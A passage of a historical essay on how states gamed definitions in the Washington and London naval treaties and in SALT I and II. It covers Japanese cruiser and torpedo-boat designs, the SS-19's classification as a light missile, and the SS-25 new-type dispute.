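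Japan built lawfully to the limit when it chose guns of exactly 6.1 inches. Preparing the hull for larger turrets was also lawful, and is among the clearest cases of definitional gaming under the naval treaties. Reporting a false displacement was a violation. It didn't break the 10,000-ton limit, since a light cruiser of 9,500 tons was legal, but it broke Article 10, which required each party to tell the others the standard displacement, dimensions and draught of every new cruiser within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion. It also concealed that four ships of 9,500 tons and two of 8,450 come to 54,900 tons, almost 4,000 more than Japan had left. Under Washington's rules, understating a cruiser's weight let a navy build a better ship, and under a cap on total tonnage it could also let the navy build more ships.

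The United States and Britain responded with large light cruisers of their own. USS *Brooklyn* also carried fifteen 6-inch guns, and Britain's *Southampton* class carried twelve. Britain followed its rivals, as it had with the 8-inch type, even though larger ships meant fewer of them. The treaty allowed it to complete only 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, enough for thirteen ships of 7,000 tons or nine of 10,000.

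### The line at 600 tons

Limits on total tonnage work only if the parties agree on which ships to count. Article 8 exempted three groups of ships, under unusually detailed conditions.

| Type of vessel | Standard displacement | Exempt only if it has none of these features |
|---|---|---|
| Small surface warship | Up to 600 tons | No conditions |
| Larger surface warship | Over 600 and up to 2,000 tons | A gun above 6.1 inches; more than four guns above 3 inches; fittings to launch torpedoes; a designed speed above 20 knots |
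| Auxiliary not specifically built to fight, such as a troop transport | No limit | Any of the four features above; armour plate; fittings to launch mines; fittings to receive aircraft from the air; more than one aircraft launcher on the centre line, or two, one on each broadside; provision to operate more than three aircraft at sea, if it can launch them |

A warship of 601 tons counted against its navy's tonnage limit if it could fire a torpedo or steam at 21 knots, but a warship of 600 tons was exempt even if it could do both. The negotiators presumably thought that so small a ship could not carry enough weapons to matter.

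Japan tested that assumption with the *Chidori* class. According to *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, in the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering accidents, the navy planned a class of 1,000-ton destroyers but did not have enough tonnage left under the treaty. In 1931 it decided to build torpedo boats below the 600-ton line instead and use them for the same work near the Japanese coast. It asked for three 5-inch guns, four torpedo tubes, 30 knots and a range of 3,000 miles. According to Navypedia, the armament made up 22.7 percent of the boat's displacement, and French and Italian boats built on the same treaty terms were far weaker.

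The builders used welding and light alloys to save weight, but the guns were in the same kind of turret as on destroyers, and each department at headquarters added its own equipment. After the launch of *Chidori* in April 1933, the yard found the boat 30 tons too heavy, with its centre of gravity 30 cm higher than planned. On trials that autumn it rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the sharper turn planned next. The yard added bulges to the sides, *Chidori* passed a second trial, and the navy accepted the class.

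*Tomozuru*, the third boat, entered service on 24 February 1934. Early on 12 March it was returning to Sasebo from a night exercise in worsening weather when its signal lamp went out. Searchers found it that afternoon, floating upside down. A cruiser towed the hull to port, and dockyard workers pumped in air and liquid food for the men still alive inside. Sixteen of the crew survived and 100 died.

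The treaty's method of measuring weight probably made the danger worse. Standard displacement excludes fuel and reserve feed water, which lie low in a hull and steady it. A small, heavily armed boat is therefore usually less stable near its treaty weight than with full tanks. *Tomozuru* was carrying a full load of torpedoes but little fuel or water that night.

According to the database, the officers who demanded so many weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed were to blame. That seems fair, since the limit created the pressure but other navies accepted weaker boats under the same rule. When the Japanese navy rebuilt the class, it fitted lighter guns, removed half the torpedo tubes and accepted a top speed of 28 knots. The rebuilt boats displaced about 600 tons, so they still complied. The next class, the *Ōtori*, displaced about 840 tons, carried torpedo tubes and could reach 30 knots, which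 put it well outside the exemption.

### The Fourth Fleet in the typhoon

On 26 September 1935, Japan's Fourth Fleet ran into a typhoon during manoeuvres 250 miles east of Honshu. Waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*. Every ship in the storm suffered some damage, according to Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident*. The hull of *Mogami*, in service for only two months, began to give way near the forward turrets, and waves crushed the front of the bridge on the carrier *Ryujo*. The authorities hid the cause, and a cable from Tokyo in the Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935) attributed the damage to a collision between four destroyers and an aircraft carrier and reported 54 men swept overboard.

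Designers of the time calculated a hull's strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high. The typhoon's waves were about twice as steep, which raised the stress on the destroyers' hulls by 45 percent amidships and 69 percent near the bow. To save weight, the designers had also thinned the reinforcement at the ends of the ship, where the load is normally lighter. In July an officer who examined wrinkled deck plates on a sister ship had reported that the whole class lacked strength and that the navy should reconsider sending it on the manoeuvres. His superior rejected the advice for fear of embarrassment.

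Kobayashi traces the weak hulls to the naval treaties, which pushed Japan to put more weapons on each ship. This explanation is only partly convincing for the two destroyers that lost their bows. Their class had been in service for seven years, so Japan designed them before the London Treaty, when no treaty limited destroyers. At most, Japan's smaller quota of battleships had made the navy want very powerful destroyers. The argument fits *Mogami* much better, because its designers were trying to pass off a large cruiser as one of small tonnage.

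To repair *Mogami*, yards replaced many of its welded joints with rivets, strengthened the hull and added large bulges for stability. The two later ships of the class came out at 11,200 tons and had lost two knots of speed. A sound ship with these guns, engines and armour therefore weighed about 32 percent more than Japan had declared.

### A carrier below the floor, and a cruiser with battleship guns

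The 1922 treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so navies could build smaller carriers outside their quotas. Japan laid down *Ryujo*, planned at about 8,000 tons, in November 1929. Five months later, Article 3 of the London Treaty redefined a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft and to let them take off and land. *Ryujo* was still on the building slip and lost its exemption.

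Japan completed *Ryujo* in 1933 with 48 aircraft and twelve 5-inch guns, a very large load for its size. After the *Tomozuru* disaster and the typhoon, the navy removed four guns and strengthened the hull. By 1936 the ship displaced about 10,400 tons, so a safe version would have exceeded the Washington treaty's 10,000-ton threshold for aircraft carriers.

London's new wording counted a ship as a carrier only if carrying aircraft was its "specific and exclusive purpose", so a cruiser with a flight deck and a few turrets was still a cruiser. The Hague Declaration had a similar gap, because it covered only shells whose "sole object" was to spread gas. The London negotiators had seen the problem, and they allowed flight decks on no more than 25 percent of each navy's cruiser tonnage. In 1936 they changed the test to ships designed or adapted "primarily" for operating aircraft.

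Germany built under a different treaty, the Versailles settlement of 1919, which allowed it six armoured ships and capped any replacement at 10,000 tons, but without Washington's 8-inch limit on guns. The first replacement, *Deutschland*, laid down in 1929, carried six 11-inch guns and could travel 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. Its designers saved weight with welding and diesel engines, kept the belt armour to about 80 mm and accepted a speed of 26 to 28 knots. The ship could outgun any treaty cruiser and outrun most battleships, and foreigners called it a pocket battleship.

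*Deutschland*'s guns made it a capital ship under the Washington treaty, so a signatory could not have treated it as a cruiser. The Washington and Versailles treaties both used a 10,000-ton limit, but Washington also limited cruisers to 8-inch guns. Germany, which was bound by Versailles, gained from that difference. *Deutschland* also broke the tonnage limit, displacing about 10,600 tons, but its guns mattered far more than the extra 600.

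### The treaty of 1936

At the next London conference, in December 1935, Japan proposed a common upper limit on all fleets. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, told a Senate committee that this would have changed the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. He argued in Davis (1936), *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, that equal fleets would have made Japan superior because the powers differed in what they had to defend. The other powers refused, and Japan left within weeks. Only Britain and the United States were willing to keep limits on total tonnage, so the conference dropped those limits.

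Britain, France and the United States signed the second London treaty on 25 March 1936. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, they agreed that before 1943 they would lay down no cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, no light cruisers above 8,000 tons, and no ordinary capital ships below 17,500 tons. Naval Gazing says the minimum for capital ships was meant to stop anyone from building an old-style treaty cruiser and calling it a capital ship. It also ruled out copies of *Deutschland* and the 16,000-ton "super-cruiser" that an American writer had proposed in 1931. The parties had learned to ban a whole range of sizes between two categories, so that a designer could gain nothing by making a ship just large enough to change category.

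The treaty also moved the exchange of information to before construction. Each party had to send the others its building programme every year. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to give the ship's displacement, dimensions, draught, horsepower, speed, fuel, guns and torpedo tubes, and any important change restarted the four months. Because so many figures had to be consistent with each other, a false displacement would have been harder to sustain than under the 1930 rules. But the parties still had no right to inspect each other's ships.

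The escalator clause dates from the 1930 treaty. Article 21 let any of the three powers exceed its tonnage limits, after notifying the other two, if it thought a non-participant's new ships had materially affected its security. The other two could then make proportionate increases. At the time, the clause mainly concerned France and Italy, which had not accepted the tonnage limits.

Under the 1936 treaty, a party that felt threatened by any country's cruiser building could return to the old 10,000-ton type after giving notice. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired an oversized battleship, carrier or submarine, the parties had to consult, and after three months each could depart from the limits as far as it thought necessary. If circumstances changed in other ways, a party could change its building programme but not exceed the limits on individual ships.

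According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the democracies wanted the clause as a hedge because they lacked the solid evidence needed for a formal accusation of cheating. To invoke the clause, a party had to show only that it needed to respond. Davis defended this looseness to the senators, saying that governments had denounced the Washington treaty for its rigidity and that a more flexible one might last longer.

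Japan's absence undid the 1936 limits one after another. The treaty capped battleship guns at 14 inches, but the cap would rise to 16 inches if any Washington signatory had not agreed to the lower one by 1 April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose. Britain had already planned its first new battleships around the 14-inch gun, and the *King George V* class kept it. The signatories also gave each other four months' notice of new ships, but Japan, whose navy worried them most, had no duty to do so and gave none.

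In early 1938 the signatories asked Japan whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. Because Japan declined to say, they invoked the escalator clause and raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The United States designed the *Iowa* class to the new limit. Japan had laid down *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons, in 1937.

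## Why could the Soviet Union deploy the SS-19 as a light missile?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit heavy ICBMs but, unlike the parties to the naval treaties, did not agree on a size that defined the category. Two years later the Soviet Union began to replace the SS-11, until then the largest light missile on either side, with the SS-19, which had about 45 percent more volume. The new missile went into the SS-11's silos, and as far as American intelligence could tell, Soviet builders enlarged those silos no further than the agreement allowed. The two governments had agreed to measure only the silos, so the SS-19 counted as a light missile.

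### What the Interim Agreement limited

The Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972 set the limits, and the two sides meant it to last five years while they negotiated a fuller agreement. In the text printed in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, Article I bars the parties from starting new fixed launchers for ICBMs after 1 July 1972. The United States then had 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618. Article II forbids them to convert launchers for light ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for heavy ICBMs of later types. Article IV permits "modernization and replacement" within these limits, and no article defines "light" or "heavy".

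Article II was aimed mainly at the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. According to the Defense Department's official history, *SALT II*, the SS-9 was the only Soviet missile in 1972 that could threaten the silos of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, which predates the signing, says that the Soviet Union would field 313 SS-9s and could not convert its other silos to take missiles of that type. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, put the launchers for the old SS-7 and SS-8 at 209. That leaves about 1,100 launchers for light missiles. Article II barred missiles like the SS-9 from these launchers, but it was much less clear about how large a missile in them could grow before it counted as heavy.

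The parties agreed on a numerical limit only for silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The American delegation made a unilateral statement about missile volume, but it did not bind the Soviet Union.

### A week of drafts

American negotiators had wanted a dividing line between light and heavy missiles in cubic metres. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper on SALT I gives the figure as 70, but its *SALT I Revisited* (1979) gives 79. The SS-11 had a volume of 69 cubic metres, so a limit of 70 would have prevented almost any growth, while 79 would have allowed about 15 percent.

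The question was still open days before the Moscow summit. On 19 May Kissinger (1972), then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote to Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in Helsinki, that Nixon wanted a final agreement by 24 May. He suggested a rule against replacing light missiles with significantly larger ones, and a side understanding that "significant" meant 10 percent. In another *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, sent around 22 May, Smith judged the Soviets unlikely to agree to any definition. He correctly expected to end up with an agreed statement on silos and a unilateral American statement.

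At the summit, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at first denied that there was a problem. *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010) quotes the American record of a discussion on 23 May, in which Brezhnev said "very irritably", "You cannot put large missiles into small holes". Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that.

At a meeting the same day, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon and Brezhnev came close to agreeing on the limit the Americans wanted. Nixon said a Senate critic could claim that modernisation would let the Soviets double the size of a missile. He proposed to announce unilaterally that the United States read "significantly" as 15 percent. Brezhnev objected, "What kind of an agreement would it be if it leads to interpretations?" Instead, he offered a joint rule that neither the silo nor the missile could grow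 significantly. They discussed 5, 10 and 15 percent, and Nixon said that the smaller the figure, the better.

Brezhnev noticed the gap that later let the Soviet Union deploy the SS-19 as a light missile. The Helsinki draft allowed "replacement" as well as "modernization", and he worried that military men would take this as permission to exchange a missile for a more powerful one. Nixon answered that nobody could increase the volume by replacing the missile, and that the Soviets had proposed the wording. Kissinger said it had been in the draft since January 1971, and Brezhnev dropped the objection.

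Near the end, Kissinger asked whether they could now instruct the delegations that neither silo size nor missile size could change. Brezhnev telephoned his colleagues but could reach only one. He then preferred to keep the Helsinki text for the time being, "the one that deals with silos only". He said the two leaders had agreed in principle and promised an answer in the morning.

When the talks moved to Kissinger, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, the drafts no longer covered the missile itself. On 24 May the Soviet side offered a text that barred any increase in silo size. Kissinger accepted it the next day, and Gromyko immediately asked to change it to "not be substantially increased", which he called a concession. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records Kissinger's answer that Gromyko was "withdrawing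 from an agreed position". Late that night Kissinger asked for a limit of 10 to 15 percent. Smirnov resisted, asking what the parties would do about a silo that had grown by 15½ percent. Kissinger told him that the Americans had discussed the volume limitation but had "not insisted on" it.

| Date in May 1972 | Proposed rule | Limits the silo? | Limits the missile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Kissinger's suggestion: no new light missile significantly larger than the largest existing one, with 10 percent as the meaning of "significant" | No | Yes |
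| 22 | Helsinki working group: no significant increase in silo dimensions | Yes, without a figure | No |
| 23 | Nixon and Brezhnev: no significant increase in silo or missile, with a percentage to follow | Yes | Yes |
| 24 | Soviet text: no increase in silo size | Yes, completely | No |
| 25 | Gromyko's revision: no substantial increase in silo size | Yes, without a figure | No |
| 26 | Final text: no significant increase in silo dimensions, meaning 10 to 15 percent | Yes | No |

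### Why Moscow refused a definition

According to Smith's Senate testimony, quoted in the 1979 Heritage Foundation paper, the Soviets refused to define heavy and light missiles on the grounds that a definition was unnecessary, because both sides already "knew what was meant" and could tell the two classes apart. This is a poor reason, since if both sides had the same line in mind, the Soviet Union would have lost nothing by writing it down.

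Secrecy is a better explanation, at least in part. Soviet officials disliked confirming anything about their own weapons. In the talks of 25 May, Kissinger had to tell Gromyko and Smirnov that they need not confirm how many missiles their old submarines carried, and Smirnov would only say that the total included the older nuclear boats "if you classify our appropriate submarines as H". A dividing line between light and heavy missiles in cubic metres would have invited questions about the volume of every Soviet missile. But Smirnov's account shows that the Americans had also offered percentages, which reveal much less. The Soviets accepted a percentage for silos but not for missiles.

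The remaining explanation is that the Soviet military already planned a larger light missile. The 1978 Heritage Foundation paper attributes the ambiguities to Soviet interests in "systems under development or soon to be tested". The timing supports this explanation, because a missile that entered service in 1974 must have been well advanced in design by May 1972. The drafts support it too, because Brezhnev twice moved towards a tight rule, and each time the Soviet position loosened after he had consulted others or his officials had taken over. When he offered to limit missiles, he may not have known what his designers needed. No Soviet document confirms any of this, but this explanation accounts for the refusals better than the other two do.

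The Americans also had reasons to settle, as their senior officials cared more that week about submarines. A cable from Washington that Kissinger read aloud on 25 May called a limit of 950 Soviet submarine-launched missiles "essential" and recommended delaying the agreement if Moscow refused it. He brought no comparable ultimatum about the volume of land-based missiles. In his memoirs, Kissinger denied that a deadline had made the negotiation hasty and claimed to have used Brezhnev's own deadline to press the Soviets. That may be right about submarines, where he got a compromise on the oldest boats, but he gave up the American demand on missile volume himself.

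### What 15 percent allows

A limit on how much a silo's dimensions can grow allows a larger percentage increase in its volume. The volume of a cylindrical silo is π/4 × d² × h, where d is its diameter and h its depth. Increasing the diameter by 15 percent multiplies the volume by 1.15², or 1.32. Increasing both diameter and depth by 15 percent multiplies it by 1.15³, or 1.52.

The common understanding referred to "dimensions" in the plural and left open whether builders could apply the full allowance to one dimension or to both. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told the Senate in 1972 that the negotiating background made the answer clear. He understood the allowance to permit an increase of up to 15 percent in one dimension, or possibly in a combination of the two, but not the full 15 percent in both. The 1978 Heritage paper pointed out that the wording could also support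 the full increase in both.

The table shows the figure each reading gives. The last column assumes that a new missile fills the same share of its silo as the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres.

| Change to the silo | Growth in silo volume | Missile that fits in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69 m³ |
| 15% deeper | 15% | 79 m³ |
| 7.5% wider and 7.5% deeper | 24% | 86 m³ |
| 15% wider | 32% | 91 m³ |
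| 10% wider and 10% deeper | 33% | 92 m³ |
| 15% wider and 15% deeper | 52% | 105 m³ |

The 1978 paper puts the SS-19 at about 100 cubic metres, 45 percent more than the SS-11. A missile that size would fit in the silo allowed under the loosest reading without any other change. Under Nitze's reading, the silo would be about a tenth too small, and Soviet designers would have had to fit the missile more closely. The 1979 paper describes the SS-19 as more than 60 percent larger than the SS-11, or at least 110 cubic metres, which would require a closer fit under every reading.

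Designers could fit a wider missile in the same silo because a missile doesn't fill its silo. In a hot launch, the usual method and the one the SS-19 used, the engine ignites at the bottom of the silo, so designers leave a gap around the missile for the exhaust to escape. This gap can take up a large share of the silo. To use invented figures, a missile 2 metres wide in a silo 3 metres wide fills only 44 percent of the silo's cross-section. If better shielding lets designers cut the gap on each side from 50 cm to 30 cm, the missile can be 2.4 metres wide, which gives it 44 percent more volume for the same length. That increase is about equal to the lower estimate of the difference between the SS-11 and the SS-19, and it would not require a larger silo.

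Cold launch makes room for an even larger missile. Compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo before the engine ignites, so the silo doesn't need a wide gap for exhaust. The defence analyst Colin Gray, quoted in the 1978 paper, estimated that this could increase the usable diameter by up to 50 percent. At that upper limit, the cross-section would be 2.25 times as large, so a silo built for an SS-11 of 69 cubic metres could hold a cold-launched missile of the same length and about 155 cubic metres. Gray concluded that the silo rule and cold launch together left no "meaningful restraint" on the size of light missiles, which would hold even with a somewhat smaller increase in diameter. The SS-17, which the Soviet Union also put into former SS-11 silos, used cold launch.

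Volume was a proxy for throw-weight, the load a missile can deliver, and American officials assumed that limiting volume would also limit throw-weight. With the same engines and fuel, a missile with 45 percent more volume can carry about 45 percent more to the same range. But better engines and a lighter structure also increase the payload per cubic metre, and even the American definition would not have counted that increase.

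### Breach, deception or lawful design

By early 1975 American intelligence had established that the SS-19 was replacing the SS-11, and critics accused the Soviet Union of violating the agreement. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for an account of this and other accusations, and on 28 February 1978 the State Department sent a report that dealt with each. The 1978 Heritage paper quotes the report at length.

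Two of the other complaints show what happened when a rule was clear. In 1973 American satellites found about 150 new silos of a different design in the Soviet missile fields. Article I would have banned them if they were launchers. The Soviets said they were underground launch-control posts, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977 because the silos were being used that way. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers that it had to give up in exchange for new submarine missiles. It admitted to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for compliance questions, that 41 were overdue before the Americans raised the issue. It also agreed to an American demand to send no more missile submarines on sea trials until it had caught up. This was a real breach of an agreed procedure, and the two governments settled it within months.

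The commission had no comparable rule to apply to the SS-19. According to the State Department's report, the Soviet delegation had maintained throughout SALT I that a definition was not essential and had made clear that it disagreed with the American statement. The report called the size of the SS-19 "not a violation" and explained that the United States had raised the subject to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles would matter in the next agreement.

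The Carter administration had a motive to reach this finding, since it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II and could hardly say that Moscow had broken SALT I. But the finding looks right, because even critics reached the same conclusion. Gray wrote that the SS-19 violated only "a unilateral American understanding" of what a light missile was. The 1978 Heritage paper concluded that the new missiles violated the American idea of the agreement's spirit "but not its letter".

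Since "heavy" is obscure, a lawyer may consult the negotiating record to interpret it. The record suggests that the two sides did not agree to limit missile volume, because they discussed such a limit and then signed a text without it. Critics could have built a stronger case on Brezhnev's summary of his conversation with Nixon on 23 May, when he said that both sides expected no significant increase "in the size of silos and missiles". There the head of the Soviet side endorsed something close to the American reading. But Brezhnev asked the same day to keep the silo-only text, and Kissinger told Smirnov two days later that the Americans had not insisted on volume.

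Brezhnev later defended the Soviet position to Kissinger, by then Secretary of State. According to an excerpt from the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said the two sides had agreed that they "could make the necessary improvements". He also complained that the Americans had found a way to put a bigger Minuteman into the same silo, "with some violations". That would not excuse a Soviet breach, but if the Americans did fit a larger missile into an old silo, they too were treating the rule as a limit on silos.

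The charge of deception is harder to judge. Brezhnev's remark about large missiles and small holes was misleading if he knew what was coming, but Kissinger was not misled and disputed it at once. The 1979 Heritage paper says that American negotiators believed, when they signed, that both sides accepted the general definition. But in their own statement of 26 May, the Americans expressed regret that the Soviet delegation "has not been willing to agree". Smith had the wording of that statement on 23 May, three days before the signing, so the negotiators knew that Moscow had refused a limit on missile volume. It is less clear whether they also knew that a particular larger missile was close to testing. In October 1972 a CIA representative told an interagency panel that the existence of "a big new missile" was confirmed, but that was the successor to the SS-9, which counted as a heavy missile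 anyway.

If anyone was misled, it was more likely Congress and the American public. On 15 June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress at the White House that "verifiable provisions and criteria" supported the ban on turning light missiles into heavy ones, above all the rule against enlarging silos significantly. He had told Brezhnev three weeks earlier that the relation between silo and missile was more complicated than that. Speaking to the press on the same day, he warned that if the Soviets used "legalistic interpretations" to challenge numbers on which the American view was beyond doubt, they would threaten the whole new relationship. When the SS-19 appeared, the United States raised the matter and kept negotiating rather than treating it as such a threat. American papers on the SALT II draft of November 1975, held at the Ford Library, still list the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved.

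The SS-19 was therefore not a violation, but it was definitional gaming if, as seems likely, Soviet negotiators kept the definition open to make room for it. Article II still held the Soviet Union to the 313 silos it already had for heavy missiles, but the negotiators had wanted it to do more. The 1978 Heritage paper describes the purpose of the heavy category as restricting Soviet payload, and the SS-19 let the Soviet Union recover some of that payload in silos where the ban on heavy missiles was supposed to limit it.

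### What the SS-19 changed for American silos

American planners feared a first strike on Minuteman. Destroying an underground silo takes a warhead that is either very powerful or very accurate. Soviet guidance was poor in 1972, so the threat came from the SS-9, which made up for inaccuracy with a large warhead. An attacker with only one warhead on each missile would also need 2,108 missiles to aim two warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos, which is more than the whole Soviet force of 1,618.

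Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, change this calculation by letting one missile release warheads towards different targets. With six on each missile, 352 missiles are enough, which is about a third of the Soviet launchers for light missiles. This requires high throw-weight because a missile has to lift all six warheads, and each must still be powerful enough to destroy a silo. Before the SS-19, American negotiators could believe that SALT had confined the danger to 313 heavy launchers. A light missile with MIRVs and much more throw-weight extended the danger to the light launchers, which were more than three times as numerous.

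James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973, made throw-weight his main argument about SALT II. According to the Defense Department history, he and his office feared that the throw-weight advantage from SALT I and better technology on the SS-18 and SS-19 would together tip the balance towards the Soviet Union. He wanted "essential equivalence", meaning equal numbers and roughly equal throw-weight. At a breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger asked whether the United States could let the Soviets have more launchers in exchange for an American lead in launchers with MIRVs. Schlesinger dismissed the idea because he thought a lead in MIRVs was worth little without accuracy and throw-weight. His example was Poseidon, the newest American submarine missile, whose warheads were too small and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos.

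Others in Washington thought the danger to Minuteman was exaggerated. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a successful strike with the SS-9 "extremely difficult, if not impossible", given the missile's reliability, its accuracy and the effects of the atmosphere on its warheads. The Air Force, which operated Minuteman, called the danger grossly exaggerated. These judgements came before the SS-19 entered service, so they do not answer Schlesinger. The National Security Council staff made an objection that also applied to the SS-19. They argued that even if every Minuteman were vulnerable, American submarines could still retaliate, and Soviet leaders would know it. Schlesinger replied that submarine missiles could not destroy Soviet silos, so a president who had lost Minuteman could strike back only at cities and would then expect the remaining Soviet missiles to destroy American cities.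 The disagreement was therefore more about whether deterrence requires the ability to hit silos in return than about the SS-19's performance, so measuring the missile could not settle it.

Pentagon analysis also suggests that a stricter definition would have added less safety than the critics thought. In 1972, under Melvin Laird, the Office of the Secretary of Defense argued that nobody could solve Minuteman's vulnerability without limiting the accuracy of Soviet missiles. With precise guidance, a small warhead can destroy a silo, so the attacker eventually needs less throw-weight. SALT I limited neither accuracy nor MIRVs. If Moscow had accepted 70 cubic metres in 1972, Soviet designers would have had to put more effort into guidance, and satellite photographs would not have shown that work.

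## Did the tighter missile definitions of SALT II and START hold?

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the successor to the Interim Agreement, in Vienna on 18 June 1979 after seven years of negotiation. The treaty defined a heavy missile by weight, limited how much a silo's volume could grow, and gave percentages for deciding when a modernised missile counted as new. The definition of a heavy missile held, largely because the Soviet Union already had the light missile it wanted. The rule for telling a new missile from a modernised one led to a dispute that continued after the treaty ended.

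### The SS-19 becomes the dividing line

*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) defines a heavy ICBM as one with a launch-weight or throw-weight greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM either party had deployed at signature. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and the decoys.

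Read alone, the definition is circular, because it uses light missiles to define heavy ones and never defines a light one. The parties solved this by using the SS-19, the missile that had made a definition necessary, as the benchmark. A common understanding, printed in *SALT II Text* (1979), describes the SS-19 as "the heaviest in terms of launch-weight and throw-weight of light ICBMs".

To get this clarity, the Americans accepted a limit based on a much larger missile than they had wanted to allow in 1972. In return they got a better measure, because a limit on throw-weight, unlike one on volume, also covers gains from better engines. The treaty also applied the SS-19's weights as limits on missiles carried by submarines and aircraft, so neither side could build a larger missile and base it elsewhere.

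SALT II also settled the argument about silos. Builders could increase a silo's original internal volume by no more than 32 percent, through its diameter, its depth or both. This matched a 15 percent increase in diameter alone and ruled out the loosest reading of the 1972 text. Two further details closed less obvious gaps:

- "Original" meant the silo's dimensions on 26 May 1972, or when it became operational if that was later. Without this, builders could have enlarged a silo twice by 32 percent and made it 74 percent larger.
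- Neither dimension could grow by more than the amount that would add 32 percent on its own. Builders therefore couldn't widen a silo by 25 percent for a fatter missile and make it shallower to keep the volume down.

The line between light and heavy missiles seems to have held. President Reagan's 1987 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* listed four Soviet violations of SALT II, and none concerned a light missile that had grown too heavy. But the line did little to protect American silos. The treaty allowed each side 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union declared 608 at signature, already more than it needed to attack every American silo.

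### One new type, and five percent

A ban on heavier missiles would not have stopped either side from replacing its light missiles with better ones. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types of ICBM, and the Soviets refused. The two sides then agreed to allow each other one new light type. This let the United States go ahead with the ten-warhead MX, while the Soviet Union had to choose between a new missile with many warheads and one with a single warhead.

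The treaty defined an ICBM as a new type if it differed from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in the number of its stages or in the type of propellant, solid or liquid, in any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five percent. Decreases counted as well as increases, but a party could remove warheads or decoys from an existing missile without creating a new type.

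The treaty set limits on the one permitted new type so that a government couldn't use the label for several different missiles. Designers change a missile a lot during testing, so the treaty let them adjust its size and weight until the twenty-fifth launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. The values at that point became the baseline, and later missiles of the type had to stay within five percent of them. The missiles in the last twelve launches before the baseline also had to stay within ten percent of one another, which stopped a government from testing very different missiles and choosing among them later.

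Other rules limited warheads. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of missile with more re-entry vehicles than it had already tested on that type, which meant six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Nor could it fit lighter re-entry vehicles than it had already tested, because that would have been a step towards fitting more of them. If an existing type had a single re-entry vehicle and a device to aim it, the vehicle had to account for at least half of the throw-weight, because a missile with one small warhead and a lot of unused lifting capacity would have been easy to convert to carry several.

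### The SS-25: an old missile or a second new one?

The Soviet Union told the United States that the SS-24, a missile roughly comparable to the MX, was the one new type it was allowed. Early in 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with a single warhead, which it described as a modernised SS-13, an ICBM from the 1960s. A modernised SS-13 would not have counted as a new type, but the Reagan administration called the SS-25 a prohibited second one.

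The SS-13 was a convenient predecessor for the SS-25 because both missiles had three stages and burned solid fuel, and the treaty definition allowed no change in either feature. The SS-16, a more recent solid-fuel missile, might have been a more natural starting point, but the Soviet Union had promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy it.

Some of the American arguments had no bearing on the treaty's definition. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* quoted Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, as saying that the SS-25 "doesn't look anything like the SS-13". The definition did not cover appearance, accuracy, electronics or whether the missile travelled on a vehicle or sat in a silo. Soviet designers could lawfully replace every part of the SS-13 as long as the result had the same stages and fuel and stayed within five percent of the old missile's dimensions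 and weights. This is probably why some analysts, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, thought the SS-25 might fit through a loophole in the definition.

The comparison of weights was a much stronger argument. Gertz (1986) reported the American claim that the SS-25 carried 50 percent more warhead weight than the SS-13, a difference of ten times the tolerance. But the tolerance applied to throw-weight, which also includes aiming devices and decoys. In an invented example, the old missile has a throw-weight of 100, with 60 for the warhead and 40 for other equipment. A new missile with a warhead of 90 and other equipment of 14 would have a throw-weight of 104, so it would comply even though its warhead was 50 percent heavier.

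The two governments also had no agreed baseline. SALT II's shared database, printed in *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, listed only the number of launchers and bombers on each side, not the length, launch-weight or throw-weight of any missile. The Soviets knew these values for the SS-13, but the Americans had to estimate them from 1960s tests. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* put the American uncertainty about the volume of existing Soviet missiles at around ten percent, twice the tolerance.

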